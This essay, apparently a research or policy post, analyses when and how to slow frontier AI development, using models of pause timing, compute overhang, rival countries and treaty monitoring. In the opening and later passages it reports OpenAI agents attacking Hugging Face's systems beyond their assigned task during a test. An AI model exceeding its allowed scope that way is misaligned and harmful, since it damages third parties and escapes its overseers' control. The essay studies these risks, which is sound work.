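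According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments changed his mind: AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task. He thinks that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. But he also calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave alignment work "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities.

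He doesn't say by how much. If two extra years removed a third of an AI risk of 0.10, or about 0.033, that would be more than sixteen times the risk those years would add at a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and more than three times the risk they would add at 0.5%.

Amodei didn't support the call for a pause in 2023. He considers it premature because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Studying their alignment was, to him, like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In Gan's terms, he thinks $m$ was close to zero then and is much higher now.

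If research keeps getting more productive as models improve, an even later pause might be better. Gan tests this with a twelve-month pause in which the company moves its research computing to safety work. He varies how productive safety research becomes by the end of the 18 months, and how much of what researchers learn from the first models still applies to the last ones.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
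|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then it lowers the risk by only three percentage points, because the models that companies build in the meantime lack the extra protection. But Gan assumes that productivity only triples. If Amodei's comparison with bacteria is fair, productivity can rise far more than that between model generations, which would strengthen the case for pausing later.

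### Ways of slowing down

The AI Futures Project lists four options for the United States. Companies could pause work on stronger models and use their computing power to serve customers. They could reserve at least, say, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. They could do AI research only with models that are, say, nine months old. Or outside assessors could enforce a ceiling on the existential risk each company creates, such as 1% a month.

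Gan compares these with a pause that moves research computing into safety, and with extra safety research that doesn't slow development. In the table, every rule except the last delays some level of AI capability by up to a year. Each number is how many percentage points the rule takes off the 75% risk.

| Rule | Fitted productivity of safety research | A quarter of that productivity |
|---|---|---|
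| Minimum computing shares for safety and customers | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause with more safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause with all computing serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Research with older models only | 6.8 | −12.1 |
| More safety research without slowing down | 29.1 | 7.4 |

The same amount of delay can therefore lower the risk a lot or raise it, depending on when it comes and how the company uses the time. A ceiling on monthly hazard lets the company run at full speed while models are weak and slows it down once they are dangerous. If safety research is unproductive, the company then spends so many more months in the most dangerous stage that the total risk rises, even though the hazard in each month is lower. Restricting research to older models has a similar effect, because it slows progress most near the end, when capability is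 rising fastest.

Extra safety research alone takes 29 points off the risk, so about half the benefit of the minimum shares is available without any delay. This fits Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and whether they hold back the ones that look wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice and moderate caution can make them very small. The disagreement matters because, if safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, none of these rules brings the risk below 54% (second column of the table).

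### When computing power keeps growing

A pause in research doesn't stop companies from installing chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does, so after a year's pause the company has four times as much as when the pause began.

This can make a pause useful even if nobody learns anything. The company resumes with more computing power, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to $H$ while the company waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the risk from 75% to about 70%. After month 12.8, a pause of this kind raises the risk, because the model the company keeps running is already too dangerous.

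The benefit of a pause depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If rushed work is more dangerous, the faster progress after the pause may cancel that benefit. Researchers use the term "compute overhang" for unused computing power that builds up during a restriction and lets AI leap ahead when the restriction ends. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project and Bostrom both warn about it. If step hazard grows with the square of speed in Gan's scenario, the catch-up adds about 0.29 of step hazard, which is more than the pause saves in state hazard, and the overall risk rises from 75% to about 78%.

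A company could avoid the leap by spending its new computing power on safety. With four times as much computing power, it could follow the original path at the original pace using an eighth of the total for capability research, instead of half. Gan considers a plan in which the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the original path a year late and puts all its remaining computing power into safety. The risk falls to 2% at the fitted productivity. At 69% of that productivity, it falls to 8%, and the hazard never exceeds about 0.05 a month.

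Under this plan, customers receive nothing until month 30, and the company gives up 13% of the value of its services over five years. No company could afford to do this while its competitors kept selling, so a government would have to impose it on every company.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can guarantee both the ceiling of 0.05 a month and a delay of at most a year, because researchers would not have time to learn enough. A government that announces both limits before anyone has measured how productive safety research is may have to break one of them.

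### When a rival is catching up

The limit of a year comes from international competition. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the model, six months behind the first. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and fewer of those ideas are left to use as the gap closes. Gan derives the 81% from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the size of the lead and the time needed to catch up.

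If both countries race at full speed, the risk of a global catastrophe in this scenario is 80%. A year's pause by the leader alone, with more safety research, lowers it to 29%. If both countries pause for a year, the risk is 27%, which is hardly better. But a joint pause can last longer without putting the leader behind, and if it lasts two years, the risk is 7%.

But the 7% assumes that the first country to complete the 18-month path will be able and willing to end the danger from the other, for example by preventing it from going further. If each country remains a danger until it has finished, the risk after the same two-year pause is 79%, because the follower still completes the path. The model also assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

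A joint pause also becomes easier to break as computing power grows. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need twelve months to reach the leader's level. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover a secret project, and deterring cheating requires more and more monitoring.

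In Gan's main example, both countries would cooperate voluntarily until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they would cooperate until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they would never start. In the main example, committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader would extend cooperation to month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and so more valuable to both. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the outset, and no agreement would be possible at the main example's costs.

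Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts for any real treaty. The shrinking time to respond is a more general result, and a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's international plan, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. However, that time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. If the two governments also stopped adding chips, a secret project would be no faster after five years than at the start, unless its methods had improved.

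Being overtaken for a while may also matter less than the example supposes. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader still reaches the final level first after resuming.

Political support for any joint slowdown is weak so far. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter controls on advanced chips.

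### Counting the people who die while waiting

The drawback of delay discussed so far is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Bostrom adds the deaths that occur in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during an operation but will certainly die without it.

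His simplest calculation asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability $x$ that it kills everyone, then lengthens the average life if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

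That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger, and a simplified version shows why his answers differ so much from those of people who care mainly about extinction. Suppose AI's cumulative risk starts at $R$ and falls at a rate $s$ a year. Waiting $D$ years gives a total of

$$H = bD + R\,e^{-sD}.$$

The best time to launch is when another year of research would remove only as much hazard as another year of waiting adds. This is also the condition that Binder found in his model, and here it gives

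$$D^{*} = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{sR}{b}.$$

If $sR$ is less than $b$ at the start, waiting is never worthwhile. For existing people, $b$ includes the risk of dying from any cause, which is about 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left. The table uses $R = 0.10$.

| Time for research to halve AI risk | Best delay if $b$ is 0.1% a year | Best delay if $b$ is 0.5% a year | Best delay if $b$ is 2.5% a year (ordinary deaths) |
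|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | 4 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 19 years | 7 years | None |
| 20 years | 36 years | None | None |
| 50 years | 24 years | None | None |
| 100 years | None | None | None |

As Bostrom also finds, the longest delays come with fairly slow research. If research is fast, more of it soon adds little, and if it is very slow, waiting is not worthwhile.

The first and last columns differ because they use different definitions of loss. When the background hazard is 0.1% a year, a two-year delay needs to cut an AI risk of 0.10 by 2% to protect civilisation. It has to cut that risk by about half to lengthen the lives of people alive today. Ordinary deaths are a terrible loss, but they don't end civilisation, so they don't belong in a calculation of existential risk.

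Bostrom explains in a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already too long. He had shown in 2003 that even a very long delay can be right for someone who also cares about future generations, if it lowers existential risk.

Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is fair to much of the paper, since high probabilities of catastrophe are often acceptable in Bostrom's calculations. But the results depend on how much people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the centuries of extra life count for less and waiting longer is usually better. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as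 longer, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch.

Because of this difference, Binder worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Someone who cares only about their own survival should accept a larger risk from AI than would be best for humanity, so a technique that makes AI somewhat safer might lead them to launch it when they would otherwise have waited.

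For many sets of assumptions, Bostrom recommends building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Gan's scenario favours an early pause and no late one. They differ mainly on how dangerous a system is once developers have built it but not fully released it. If developers can contain the system, a late pause adds little risk and lets researchers study the system they need to make safe. If they can't, the late pause comes when the danger is greatest. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that developers can't contain such systems, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

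### How a delay could make things worse

The case against delay is strongest when several of these problems occur together. In one such scenario, the leading country pauses late, when its best models are already dangerous, and keeps them in service to please customers. Safety researchers learn little because companies have reserved no computing power for them. Meanwhile, more people learn how to make pathogens, so the background hazard rises. A rival that takes fewer precautions catches up, and once the pause ends, both countries rush ahead with the chips they have accumulated.

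Slowing the leader alone can raise the global risk even if not all of this goes wrong. With a rival racing at full speed, the ceiling on monthly hazard raises the risk from 80% to 97% in Gan's simulation, and restricting research to older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader near the end, which lets the rival catch up when the rival's AI is most dangerous. Reserving 25% of computing for safety and 5% for capability research lowers the risk to 41%, because it spreads the delay over the whole period and allows much more research.

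The break-even rule can include a rival. Let $q$ be the probability that a delay hands the lead to a less careful developer, and $\Delta$ the extra cumulative risk if it does. Safety gains now help only if the careful developer stays ahead, so the delay lowers the expected total when

$$(1-q)\,rR > bD + q\Delta.$$

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, a two-year delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the risk from AI is 10%, a careful developer would have to use the delay to make its AI 2% safer for the delay to be worthwhile. That figure rises to 28% if the delay also creates a 20% chance that a less careful developer takes the lead with AI that is twice as dangerous. The possibility of losing the lead adds 2 percentage points to the expected risk, ten times as much as the two extra years of background hazard.

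For most plausible background hazards, then, the case that a short delay is dangerous is stronger if it rests on rivalry than on asteroids, nuclear war or pandemics. Background hazard matters more if the delay lasts decades, or if the hazard is rising, because a delay adds years at the end of the wait, when the hazard is highest. If AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year now but grows by 10% a year, a two-year delay adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.2 if the hazard stayed constant.

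Governments can keep the delay and still reduce the danger from rivals by slowing the spread of the leader's ideas. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which those ideas reach the follower lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. The leader can then pause for longer, and the global risk falls from 29% to 18%. Gan doesn't estimate what such secrecy would cost or whether companies could achieve it.
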